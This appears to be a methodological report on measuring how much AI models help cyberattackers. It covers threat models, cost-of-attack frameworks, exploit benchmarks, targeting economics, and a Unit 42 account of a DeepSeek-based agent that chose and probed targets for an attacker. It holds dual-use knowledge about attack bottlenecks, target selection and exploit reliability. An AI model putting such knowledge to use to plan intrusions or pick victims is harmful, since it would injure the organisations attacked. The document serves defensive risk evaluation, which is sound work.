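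According to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, AI developers typically start with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on infrastructure, and work backwards. They use past cases like NotPetya as a guide. They write down what the attack requires and which vulnerabilities count, trace the attack stage by stage, and ask where an attacker would need AI help or gain a large advantage from it. They may then match those stages to particular tests. Developers need to revise the scenario regularly because attackers keep trying new ways to use AI tools.

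To find the limiting stage, evaluators can estimate how much more harm an attacker would do if one stage required no resources and always succeeded, while the others stayed the same. They can repeat this for each stage and compare the estimates. If two stages limit the attacker almost equally, removing one obstacle gains the attacker little, because the other soon becomes the limit.

### A novice, a ransomware group and a state

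The table sets out three hypothetical threat models. The last row is a judgement about each attacker, not a measurement.

| | Lone novice | Ransomware group | State unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One person with no security training | Four experienced criminals | Fifty specialists |
| Target | Any small firm | Firms with 20–200 employees | One electricity company |
| Route | A public exploit | Unpatched gateways or bought passwords | Whatever works, including zero-days |
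| Aim | Steal data and sell it | Collect ransoms | Cut the power on a chosen day |
| Resources | $300 and some free evenings | $20,000 and three months | Millions of dollars and several years |
| Probable limiting stage | First access: getting an exploit to work on a real system | Lateral movement: hours of skilled work inside each network | Disruption: controlling equipment that the unit must first study |

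The novice can get code easily. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mentions a criminal AI service that supplies malicious code with instructions for as little as $300. But the output of such services often contains significant errors, which less skilled users frequently miss. If an exploit returns nothing, a novice can't tell whether the target is patched, the address is wrong or the code is broken. AI agents that read error messages and try again make this less of a problem. The PaperCut attacker's agents did that, though there is no evidence that the person directing them was a novice.

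A ransomware group already knows how to run an attack and can buy access to its victims, but it has too few people. CSIS cites an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that moderately resourced attackers are likely to gain the most from AI, because they know enough to check a model's output but used to lack the staff to work quickly on many victims. Max Smeets, who researches state cyber operations and ransomware at ETH Zurich, describes another task these groups used to struggle with in *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. They stole gigabytes of files and couldn't work out what they had, especially in a foreign language. AI can now summarise the files, which helps the group put pressure on the victim. Smeets admits that this is hard to prove from outside.

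For the state unit, the hard part is hitting a specific target at a specific time with a specific effect. Smeets compares two thefts of a handbag from a car. Anyone with a hammer can smash the window of a parked car on a dark street. Taking the bag at 2 pm from a moving car with a particular number plate requires planning, information and probably a team. Stuxnet, the malicious program that destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran, resembled the second theft. The United States and Israel, which allegedly built it, mapped the plant and reconstructed part of it with real centrifuges to test the code repeatedly.

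*SoK* likewise argues, in discussing AI and industrial systems, that some techniques carry over from office networks, but the attacker still has to know the equipment's communication protocols, the physical process and the engineering of the particular site. A tool that writes exploits does not supply this knowledge. A state that only wants to cause damage somewhere, at any time, has a much easier job, so naming "a state" as the attacker, like naming "criminals", is not enough to define a threat model.

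An AI tool can also move an attacker from one threat model to another. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls this *target uplift*, as when a group that used to attack small firms starts attacking larger, richer and perhaps better-defended ones. The study found no simple equation for it and instead ran the same ransomware scenario against a small and a large enterprise. An evaluator who writes a threat model for small firms should therefore write a second one for the next size up. *Volume uplift* is easier to calculate. It is the number of attempts per attacker multiplied by the number of attackers, with AI, divided by the same product without it. If each group makes twice as many attempts and there are 50% more groups, volume uplift is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Harm also triples only if the success rate and the loss per victim stay the same.

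### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez and colleagues designed their 2025 framework to make test scores useful to defenders. They point out that a company can't tell from a model's high score in reverse-engineering software what to spend its security budget on. They propose tracking attackers' costs much as statisticians track inflation. Just as a statistical office prices the same basket of goods every month, an evaluator would estimate the cost of the same set of attacks for every new model.

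To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, by people in over 20 countries, along with Google's records of real incidents. The attempts ranged from looking up published vulnerabilities to finding sensitive documents in stolen data. They chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

- *phishing*;
- *malware*, meaning malicious programs, including ransomware;
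- *denial of service*, which overloads a website or network until it stops working;
- *man-in-the-middle* attacks, which intercept communication between two parties;
- *SQL injection*, which slips database commands into a website's input fields;
- *zero-day attacks*;
- *cross-site scripting*, which plants code in a web page so that it runs in visitors' browsers.

These types are only a starting point for threat models. They partly describe the method but don't specify the attacker, the target or the resources. They also overlap, since malware can arrive by phishing or through a zero-day. The 12,000 attempts show what people asked an AI model to do, but not whether the answers helped them.

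For each type, Rodriguez and colleagues listed likely obstacles based on incident investigations by Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary. They then checked the list with ten of Google's offensive security experts, who estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 famous attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. They gave a range of working days and expenses for each phase, and a second expert reviewed every case. The team converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and called any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

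| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The shares must be averages over all 13 attacks, because they add up to about 100% and several are below the 10% that defines a bottleneck. That definition is generous enough to include phases with a below-average share, since seven equal phases would each take about 14%. The 13 attacks have 34 bottlenecks in total.

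Preparing the exploit and the malicious program took the largest average share of the cost. This work cost $206,700 on average, or about five months of one specialist's time at the assumed salary. But Rodriguez and colleagues picked these attacks for their exceptional impact, and many came from states that built their own tools. The shares probably don't hold for a group that attacks wholesalers with a ready-made exploit. The sample is also small enough that one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, raises the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000.

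A deeper limitation is that the experts estimated the cost of attacks that had succeeded, so the survey measures how much work a stage takes but not how often attackers fail at it. The domain takeovers in the PaperCut campaign were quick, so that stage would look trivial in a cost survey, but the attacker is known to have completed it on very few of the compromised servers.

In the last steps of the framework, the evaluator tests a model on the bottlenecks and combines the results into a "cost differential score". The tests measure how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily it repeats the task on other targets. Rodriguez and colleagues don't give a formula for the score. The simplest version multiplies each phase's share of the cost by the fraction that AI saves, then adds up the results. With the average shares in the table, eliminating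 the cost of weaponization would reduce the total cost of an attack by 36%, compared with only 3% for installation.

### What Gemini 2.0 Flash could do

To try out the method, Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of the AI model Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a testing company. Private challenges are less likely to have been in a model's training data. In each challenge, the model could use at most 30 commands to break into a small test system and find a hidden piece of text.

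The model solved 11 of the 50: both basic checks, 4 of 8 easy challenges, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often got a command's syntax wrong, fell back on generic strategies or kept retrying small variations of something that hadn't worked. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model did not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

They also report success rates for four groups of skills, but not the number of challenges in each. The rates fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, which add up to 11 of 50. If these inferred counts are right, we can calculate how uncertain each rate is.

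| Skill | Reported success rate | Inferred count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% | 6 of 15 | 16–68% |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Reconnaissance | 11% | 1 of 9 | 0.3–48% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6% | 1 of 16 | 0.2–30% |

All four intervals overlap, and even the gap between the top and bottom rows is weak evidence of a real difference in skill. If the model were equally good at both skills, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time, and four skills give six pairs in which such a gap could appear. Solving one more reconnaissance challenge would have doubled that score to 22%.

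Difficulty could also explain the order. The model solved 6 of the 10 easiest challenges and 5 of the other 40, so a group with more easy challenges would score higher whatever skill it tested. Rodriguez and colleagues report results by skill and by difficulty, but not by both together. They suggest that the operational security challenges relied less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands, another explanation that has little to do with evasion. Solving 1 of 9 reconnaissance challenges also does not support their statement that AI shows "significant potential" in that skill.

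The 2025 framework's scores are too old to judge a current model, but an evaluator can still use its method. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of cybersecurity challenges, and that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute.

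### One exploit, many victims

Cost shares also depend on how many victims an attacker wants. Someone writes an exploit once and can use it many times, whereas the work inside each victim's network starts afresh. Suppose that the exploit takes *F* = 200 hours and each victim takes *v* = 20 hours. An attack on *N* victims then takes

*T* = *F* + *vN* = 200 + 20*N* hours.

The exploit accounts for 200 of 220 hours with one victim, but 200 of 2,200 with 100 victims. The table compares an AI tool that eliminates the hours spent on the exploit with one that automates 90% of the work on each victim.

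| | One victim | 100 victims | Victims possible in 2,200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tool | 220 hours | 2,200 hours | 100 |
| Exploit is free | 20 hours (−91%) | 2,000 hours (−9%) | 110 |
| 90% of per-victim work automated | 202 hours (−8%) | 400 hours (−82%) | 1,000 |
| Both | 2 hours (−99%) | 200 hours (−91%) | 1,100 |

The free exploit saves 200 hours in total, while the automation saves 18 hours per victim, so the automation saves more time if there are 12 or more victims. The right-hand column matters most for harm, because a group that saves time will probably use it to attack more firms. In the same time, the group can attack 10 more victims with the free exploit, or 900 more with the automation.

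The limiting stage can then change. Once the group has automated its work on each victim, the exploit takes half of the 400 hours needed for a 100-victim campaign, so eliminating that time would halve the total. A tool that added little in last year's evaluation may therefore add a lot this year, even if the tool itself hasn't changed.

This calculation leaves out two features of real campaigns. First, exploits stop working as firms install patches. If the group needs a new one after every 25 victims, it spends 800 hours on exploits in a campaign of 2,800 hours, so eliminating that work saves 29% of its time instead of 9%. Second, many attacks earn nothing. If only 10 of the 100 victims pay, a campaign with a single exploit takes 220 hours of work per ransom, and eliminating the exploit work lowers that only to 200. A tool that saves no time but raises the number of paying victims to 20 lowers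 it to 110, an improvement that evaluators would miss if they recorded only time saved.

### When a password is cheaper

So far, the group could get in only through the exploit. Now suppose it can also buy an employee's password for the price of 5 hours' work per victim, and needs the same 20 hours of work afterwards.

| Victims | Own exploit | Bought passwords | Free exploit | Saving over the cheaper old route |
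|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 hours | 25 hours | 20 hours | 5 hours (20%) |
| 10 | 400 hours | 250 hours | 200 hours | 50 hours (20%) |
| 100 | 2,200 hours | 2,500 hours | 2,000 hours | 200 hours (9%) |

For one victim, the saving drops from 200 hours to 5, because the group would have bought the firm's password rather than spend 200 hours writing an exploit. If the AI tool only halved the time needed to write the exploit, it would save the group nothing, since the attack would still take 120 hours, compared with 25 using a bought password. Without the tool, writing an exploit saves time only if the group uses it on more than 40 victims.

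The baseline for uplift should include other ways to gain access besides writing an exploit. A test that compares people who write exploits with and without AI would show a 91% saving in the single-victim case, which would be correct for that task but would leave out those alternatives.

The wholesaler could close the password route by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key. If that worked every time, the free exploit would again save the group 200 hours. Whether the same tool is decisive or almost worthless can therefore depend on the target's other defences.

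### How much exploits matter

Specialists disagree about how often exploits limit an attack. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan asked AI agents based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. The agents worked under six combinations of protections and goals and produced more than 40 exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most scenarios took less than an hour. The successful run on the hardest one took just over three hours and cost about $50.

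Heelan concludes that exploit writing will soon depend on how much computing an attacker can pay for rather than how many hackers they employ. He says this requires an agent that can search for a solution without human help and has a fast, accurate way to check whether it has found one. Exploit writing meets both conditions because the agent can work on its own copy of the software, fail many times unnoticed, and test whether the exploit works.

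The later stages lack this advantage. An attacker has to carry out initial access, lateral movement, persistence and theft at least partly inside the victim's live network, where one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan says his experiment reveals less about these tasks, but he doesn't expect them to stay out of reach. He suggests watching a similar civilian job, site reliability engineering. These engineers keep large online services running, and they also work on live systems where a single mistake, such as deleting the main database, can't be undone. If companies succeed in selling AI agents that do this job unaided, the same models can probably work inside a victim's network.

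He is careful to note that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engines in major browsers, and that the agents used known gaps in the protections instead of breaking them in new ways. Anthropic's later tests on Firefox patches partly address the first limitation. His distinction between offline and live work is sound, but how much it matters depends on the threat model. An alarm can end years of preparation if a state triggers it at the only electricity company it wants to attack, while a mass attacker who triggers one at one of 500 print servers loses only that server and can learn from the mistake. Attackers can also move some live work offline by building a copy of the target, as the makers of Stuxnet did, though this costs much more for a unique industrial plant than for a standard office network.

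*Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) divides what a military hacking unit needs into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, or PETIO. Smeets puts people first, including linguists, lawyers and experts on the target country as well as hackers. He quotes Rob Joyce, who led the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency, as saying that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Testing is also expensive, because an attack tool has to work under whatever conditions exist at the target. In the Hear This Idea interview, Smeets calls exploits "perhaps the least important component" of a military cyber force. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) likewise says the ease of attack and defence depends on how well an organisation manages complex technology.

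If people are the scarce resource, AI exploit writing matters less than the headlines suggest. But an AI agent that could do the work of the analysts, translators and testers would relieve the shortage Smeets describes, which is a reason to test AI tools on those jobs too.

Volodymyr Styran and Denys Yashchuk go further than Smeets, objecting that PETIO treats exploits as a separate category when an exploit is only one way of getting access. Their alternative, ACORDIA, has three core elements: access, control (staying in and moving around) and analysis (understanding the target and its defenders during the operation). Organisation, research, development and infrastructure support these. Risky Bulletin's *Between Two Nerds* (2026) describes the two as members of Ukraine's cyber security agency.

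Their evidence comes from 46 reports on Russian operations by CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's incident response team, and from a survey of 25 professionals who test networks by breaking into them. *Exploits Were Never the Point*, a summary by one of the two (arunninghacker, 2026), reports that 35% of the operations succeeded without any software exploit, and that 58% of first entries did not involve one. The two found no exploits in persistence, command and control, or data theft. The professionals knew that exploits matter most at entry, but they overestimated how often attackers use them by 14 to 55 percentage points, depending on the phase. That should make us cautious about cost estimates from similar experts, including the ten at Google.

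The figures don't quite fit the claim that exploits matter almost only for initial entry. If both percentages refer to all 46 operations, about 27 began without an exploit but only 16 finished without one. In about 11 operations, then, the attackers would have used an exploit later, perhaps to gain more rights on a machine they had already entered. The sample also covers only one country's wartime attacks on another. For comparison, arunninghacker cites Verizon's figure that roughly 20% of breaches involved exploits and Mandiant's that 33% of first entries did. He also cites CrowdStrike's finding that 79% of intrusions involved no malware, but this is weaker support because an attacker can use an exploit and then work entirely with the victim's own software.

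The main reply to Smeets and ACORDIA is that all these percentages reflect how hard exploits were to obtain in the past. Joyce preferred other routes because they were easier, less risky and often more productive. If AI makes exploits easy to obtain, that comparison changes. Records of past intrusions can't show by how much, because they leave out the organisations that attackers passed over for lack of a practical way in. CSIS notes that Mythos found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, but also stresses that Anthropic has limited access to the model and that most AI-assisted attacks still use familiar methods.

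arunninghacker agrees that an exploit is the right choice against a hardened perimeter when there is no alternative. He answers that AI makes phishing and password theft cheaper too, probably faster than it does exploits, so the ratio between them will stay much the same or tilt further away from exploits. He offers no measurements for this. Even if he is right about the ratio, cheaper attacks by both routes would still mean more victims.

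Smeets accepts in the interview that neither WannaCry nor NotPetya would have spread so widely without the leaked American tools, but he points out that other attackers have caused serious damage without a zero-day. An exploit can therefore be enough to cause great harm in one scenario and unnecessary in another.

Readily available exploits should therefore matter most against organisations that have already closed the easier routes in. They are also more likely to watch their networks closely, so an attacker who gets in may soon be caught. A lone novice with a perfect exploit for a bank's gateway would still have to get past the bank's security team. A state unit or an experienced ransomware group could do much more with the same exploit, so a threat model for hardened targets should start with these groups.

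## Measuring AI help with finding and choosing targets

A ransomware group with a working exploit still has to decide which firms to use it on. It needs to know which systems it can reach, which of those are vulnerable, and which are worth the effort. Evaluators should test separately how much an AI tool helps with each of these.

### Reachable, vulnerable and worth attacking

Scanning services such as Shodan, Censys and the Chinese service FOFA already show which systems an attacker can reach. They regularly contact addresses across the internet, record which software replies, and let customers search the results. An AI tool that only runs such a search adds little, because a person can do it in minutes.

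The results still need sorting. When a serious flaw in n8n, a program for automating office work, became public, the non-profit Shadowserver found more than 105,000 vulnerable installations, according to Cybersecurity Dive, while Censys found 26,512. Some apparent systems are decoys. In *There Are Too Many Damn Honeypots*, Baines started with about 240,000 apparent servers running Confluence, a program for sharing documents within a company. He removed the decoys, which he identified by small errors in their replies. That left about 4,200 servers, so an attacker who trusted the original list would have wasted about 56 of every 57 attempts.

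To judge whether a system is vulnerable, the services either look up the version number that the software returns or send a harmless test request that reveals the flaw. *Trust but Verify* (Huang, Griffioen and colleagues, 2025) checked about 105,000 addresses with Nuclei, a free tool that sends such requests. For 18 of the 21 flaws that Shodan had judged by version number, Nuclei contradicted more than 95% of Shodan's reports. One reason is that a fix doesn't always change the version number, as with PHP. For the 17 flaws that Shodan had judged by test request, Nuclei confirmed most of Shodan's reports, but for 10 of those flaws it also found 2 to 36 times as many vulnerable systems. The true numbers are unknown, so some of the extra finds may be Nuclei's mistakes. But on 43 test machines that the researchers set up, Nuclei found 15 of the 19 vulnerable ones and raised no false alarms.

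Attackers can therefore find weak systems easily once somebody has published a reliable check for the flaw. They still need judgement for new flaws and for flaws that are dangerous only with certain settings. Value is harder to judge, because attackers can't tell from a scan whether the wholesaler has an offline backup or enough money to pay a ransom.

### Herley's argument

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has long argued that this difficulty protects most people. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares attacks that cost almost nothing per person, such as spam, with attacks that take work on each victim. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. At minimum wage, that sum covers an hour of work on each of 386 people. To earn as much as the spammer, an attacker who works this way has to make about 900,000 times as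 much per person targeted. That is possible only if a few people are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can tell who they are.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, turns this into a formula. Suppose that a share *d* of *N* possible targets is *viable*, meaning that an attack on them brings a net gain *G*. An attack on any other target loses its cost, *C*. If the attacker goes after a share *t* of the viable targets and a share *f* of the others, the expected profit is

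(*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*) × *N*.

The attacker can raise *t* only by accepting more mistakes, which raises *f*. In Herley's example, the attacker can tell a viable target from a non-viable one 90% of the time, and *G* is nine times *C*. If 10% of targets are viable, the attacker profits most by attacking 82% of the viable ones. If only 1% are viable, the attacker profits most by attacking 34% of them, because attacking more would mean attacking too many worthless targets as well. A tenfold drop in the number of viable targets therefore reduces the number of victims 24-fold.

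### What happens when AI lowers the cost

AI could weaken this protection by making each attack cheaper or the attacker's choices more accurate. The table's example has 100,000 firms, of which 1,000 would pay a $10,000 ransom, and an attack that costs $1,000 per firm. The first two rows use Herley's figures, and the third extends his statistical model to an attacker who can tell firms that would pay from those that wouldn't 99% of the time.

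| | Paying firms attacked | Other firms attacked | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 340 | 1,290 | $1.8 million |
| Each attack costs $100 | 820 | 18,000 | $6.3 million |
| Choices are 99% accurate | 820 | 870 | $6.5 million |

Both kinds of help more than double the number of paying victims. But the cheaper attacks hit 14 times as many other firms as before, which gives defenders many more chances to notice the campaign. An attacker who chooses targets better earns slightly more and attacks hardly any more firms than before. A test that measures only the cost of each attack would miss this difference.

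Herley doubts that attackers can choose so accurately when viable targets are rare. They would need hundreds of past victims to learn from, and they can't find those victims until they know how to choose targets. An AI model might need fewer examples because its training data already includes a good deal of information about companies. But it may still lack information about a company's backups and cash reserves, which seldom appears on the company's website.

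There is better evidence that AI can identify valuable data after a break-in. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that language models could let criminals attack many people while tailoring each attack. They tested models on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its finds were correct. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its finds were correct. The language model search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. The team acknowledges that some of its attacks were still too expensive to use widely.

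If breaking in takes little effort, a group could break into many systems first and then use the victims' files to choose which to pursue. The PaperCut attacker, who compromised 440 servers and followed up on only some of them, could have done this. Evaluators should therefore also test how well a tool chooses among systems that an attacker has already entered.

Even with AI, personalising emails may cost too much for the cheapest attacks. If personal details made the spam campaign 4.5 times as successful, adding them would be worthwhile only at a cost below about 0.003 cents per email. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of a personalised email at less than a cent with GPT-3.5. Even a tenth of a cent would have been more than 30 times the spammer's limit, though trivial for a group hoping for a $10,000 ransom.

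Another limit is that attackers still have to turn access into money. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that thieves with stolen bank passwords run short of people willing to pass the money on, because banks reverse most fraudulent transfers. A tool that finds more account holders to rob doesn't remove that shortage.

### An agent that chose its own targets

In July 2026 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, described an attacker in Zhuhai, China, who had left much of the choice of targets to an AI agent. The agent ran on a DeepSeek model and took instructions through the messaging app Telegram. It accidentally exposed its operator's files to the internet, so the researchers could read the log of a session from 7 May.

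The agent began with Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84 installations through FOFA and one that ran a vulnerable version, but the exploit needed a setting that this installation didn't have. The agent decided that Langflow had too few users to be worth more time. It then counted the installations of ten product families, looked for popular public exploits and compared how severe the flaws were. It chose n8n, which had 647,017 installations in FOFA's data, 25,209 of them in China, and a flaw with the highest possible severity score.

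The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese installations and probed roughly 40. Most didn't respond. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the exploit also required a web form that accepted files without a login, and the agent found none. The log ends there, and Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the operator after the initial task.

The operator did better with campaigns run by hand.

| Target chosen by | Software | Result |
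|---|---|---|
| Agent | Langflow | 1 vulnerable version, no break-in |
| Agent | n8n | 3 vulnerable versions, no break-in |
| Operator | Citrix NetScaler, used for remote access | Data stolen from 3 organisations |
| Operator | Marimo, used for data analysis | Commands run on 11 systems |
| Operator | Apache Tomcat and a Windows VPN service | 12 systems attacked, no confirmed break-in |

This comparison between a person and an AI isn't fair, because the two used different flaws and the operator may have had AI help too. He maintained a news service that used DeepSeek to pick out exploitable flaws, and there were signs that he had used OpenAI's Codex in the folders where he developed exploits.

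The agent's reasoning was nonetheless poor. It took the large number of installations to mean many possible victims, when it should have considered how many had the unprotected form. Four months earlier, *The Ni8mare Test* (King, 2026) had reported that none of the n8n installations run by customers of the security company Horizon3.ai were affected, even those with vulnerable versions. The agent also chose by popularity and severity, and the published log contains no attempt to work out what any particular owner would lose or pay.

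Unit 42 calls the margin of failure narrow because targets with weaker settings would have been open to attack. King's finding suggests that such targets were rare, but the agent's sample was too small to show whether they were. If 1% of the Chinese installations (about 250) had been exploitable, an attacker who checked 40 at random would still have had a 67% chance of finding none of them.

UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) argues that an attacker no longer has to ask whether a small Texas college is worth an afternoon, "because the afternoon costs nothing". An afternoon of an agent's time is cheap, but each additional target still adds to the cost. The agent in this campaign looked at only about 100 of 25,209 systems, probably to save computing, according to Unit 42. If attacks did cost nothing, the protection Herley describes would be gone, because attackers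 would have no reason to skip anyone.

### Three measures and a worked example

Evaluators can measure a tool's help with targeting in three ways:

- *Share really vulnerable*: the percentage of listed systems that have the flaw in a form the attacker could use. Evaluators should also count the vulnerable systems that the list misses, because a tool could score 100% by naming a single safe bet.
- *Cost per confirmed target*: all spending, including time lost on false leads, divided by the number of systems confirmed as vulnerable.
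- *Value of the targets chosen*: the total loss that successful attacks on the chosen firms would cause.

Suppose an evaluator builds a test network of 1,000 systems, each assigned to a firm, and makes 50 of them vulnerable. Five of those 50 firms would lose $200,000 each in an attack, and the other 45 would lose $10,000 each. The attacker has time to attack ten firms. The scan costs $100, the AI tool costs another $200, and checking each listed system costs $10 in labor. All the results in the table are invented.

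| Method | Systems listed | Really vulnerable | Cost per confirmed target | Loss at the ten chosen firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scan by version number, random choice | 400 | 40 (10%) | $103 | $290,000 |
| Scan plus free checking tool, largest firms first | 50 | 40 (80%) | $15 | $480,000 |
| AI-filtered list, AI's choice | 60 | 36 (60%) | $25 | $670,000 |

Compared with the plain scan, the AI tool cuts the cost per confirmed target by three-quarters and more than doubles the loss. But a competent attacker would already use the free checking tool and look up the size of each firm. Compared with that baseline, the AI tool finds four fewer confirmed targets, and each costs more. Its uplift comes entirely from choosing better firms, which adds $190,000, or 40%, to the loss.

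For this attacker, the extra $10 per target hardly matters. An attacker who planned to hit every vulnerable system would be better off without the AI tool, since they wouldn't need help choosing targets and the tool's list would be shorter. The evaluator should also repeat the test on other sets of firms, because the $190,000 comes from picking three of the five most valuable firms instead of two, which could easily be luck.

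### How these tests mislead

Invented target data can make the choice too easy. If an evaluator writes profiles of fictional firms and mentions that one has high revenue and no backups, the tool is given facts that a real attacker would have to find out. Records of real attacks would make a better test, if the tool is given only what an outsider could have seen before the attack. Huang and colleagues suggest that insurers' claims data could show which scanning services are accurate. The same data could also show which firms suffered large losses. The attacks should be more recent than the model's training data, because otherwise the model may have learned who the victims were.

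Other tests contain too few false leads, or none. The reconnaissance challenges that Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly failed gave the model its target, so they couldn't show whether it would have picked a good one. Even a test with a realistic mix of systems can overstate accuracy if too many of them are vulnerable. On the 43 test machines that Huang and colleagues set up, 86% of the systems that Shodan flagged as vulnerable were. But 19 of the 43 were vulnerable, a far higher share than an attacker would usually meet. Among the machines for which it had results, Shodan flagged 12 of the 16 vulnerable ones and 2 of the 18 others. With the same error rates and only one vulnerable machine in 100, about 6% of the machines it flagged would be vulnerable.

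Without a baseline, ordinary automation can look like AI uplift. Unit 42 writes that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes, but it doesn't describe a comparison with someone using existing tools. The operator's own campaigns relied on FOFA searches and custom scanning programs, which also check many systems without a person examining each one.

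## Measuring AI help with delivery and first access

An attacker who has chosen a firm still has to gain working access to it by delivering an exploit or a message, or by using a stolen password. Attempts often fail at this stage, even with an exploit that worked every time on the attacker's own machines. Most tests of AI models measure whether a model can write an exploit or a convincing email, but an estimate of harm also needs to include how often that exploit or email would give an attacker access.

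### Why a working exploit fails in the field

People who write exploits usually practise on a copy of the software whose version and settings they know, but at the wholesaler they have to guess both. The gateway may run a slightly different version, or the contractor may have switched off the feature that contains the flaw. A firewall in front of the gateway may drop the request, just as a mail filter may discard a phishing email.

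A failed exploit can also crash a real gateway and prompt the contractor to inspect it. Anthropic's page *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers may get only one attempt. Stability is therefore often critical in exploits that people buy and sell.

The probabilities of getting past each of these obstacles multiply. Suppose an exploit works 90% of the time against gateways with the right version and settings. On the attacker's list, 40% of the gateways run that version, and 70% of those have the right settings. Filters let 80% of the requests through. The chance of success per attempt is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 20%. The table compares two AI tools that could help with a list of 100 gateways.

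| | Attempts | Break-ins | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tool | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| AI makes the exploit fully reliable | 100 | 22 | 78 |
| AI recognises the right version in advance | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The more reliable exploit adds two victims. Recognising the version adds no victims on this list, but it avoids 60 failures, any of which might have raised an alarm. An attacker with a longer list could use the time saved to break into two and a half times as many gateways. A laboratory test of exploit writing would detect only the improvement in reliability.

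### What exploit benchmarks score

Cheng and colleagues report results on two academic benchmarks from 2026. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch. Software then checks for 16 abilities, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses within V8. It repeats the harder checks with the memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that works with only one arrangement fails.

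Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. One other model on the public scoreboard did so on 2, with the help of proprietary supporting software, and the rest did so on none. The figure of 21 combines two variants of the test with three trials each, so the model had six chances at every vulnerability. Its success rate per trial could be from 9%, if it succeeded once in six on each of the 21, to 51%, if it succeeded all six times on each. The per-trial rate hardly matters to an attacker working offline, because one good exploit is enough. But "21 of 41" isn't the chance that an exploit will work when an attacker uses it against a victim.

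The publicly known exploits for a 2023 flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. That reliability would help an attacker with a single attempt a lot, but a benchmark that only counts exploited vulnerabilities would score the exploits the same.

ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions, is much larger. It has 898 patched vulnerabilities in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to run code on a test machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview retrieved the text through the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%) and through any flaw in 226 (25%). The older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 15 and 36 cases, respectively. Attackers don't care which flaw lets them in, so the counts for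 any flaw are more relevant to harm.

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | The wholesaler's gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | Supplied | Supplied | Attacker has to find out |
| Information about the flaw | The patch | A description and a triggering input | The public warning, perhaps the patch |
| Built-in protections | V8's own barrier is on | Off in the main results | Whatever the owner has switched on |
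| Filters and alarms | Not part of the test | Not part of the test | Unknown |
| A failed try | Costs some of the budget | Costs some of the two hours | May crash the gateway or alert the contractor |

ExploitGym leaves off protections such as memory randomization, which defeated most of the public exploits for the PHP flaws. The top level of ExploitBench gives an attacker control of one browser tab. To harm someone, the attacker would still have to get that person to open a web page, and would then have to break out of the tab.

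These gaps matter less for some targets, such as smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Anyone can send a transaction to a public contract, and the exploit itself takes the money, so a benchmark that tests the exploit covers most of the attack. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 smart contracts in a simulation. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. However, each model had eight tries per contract, and a real contract's owner might react to the first.

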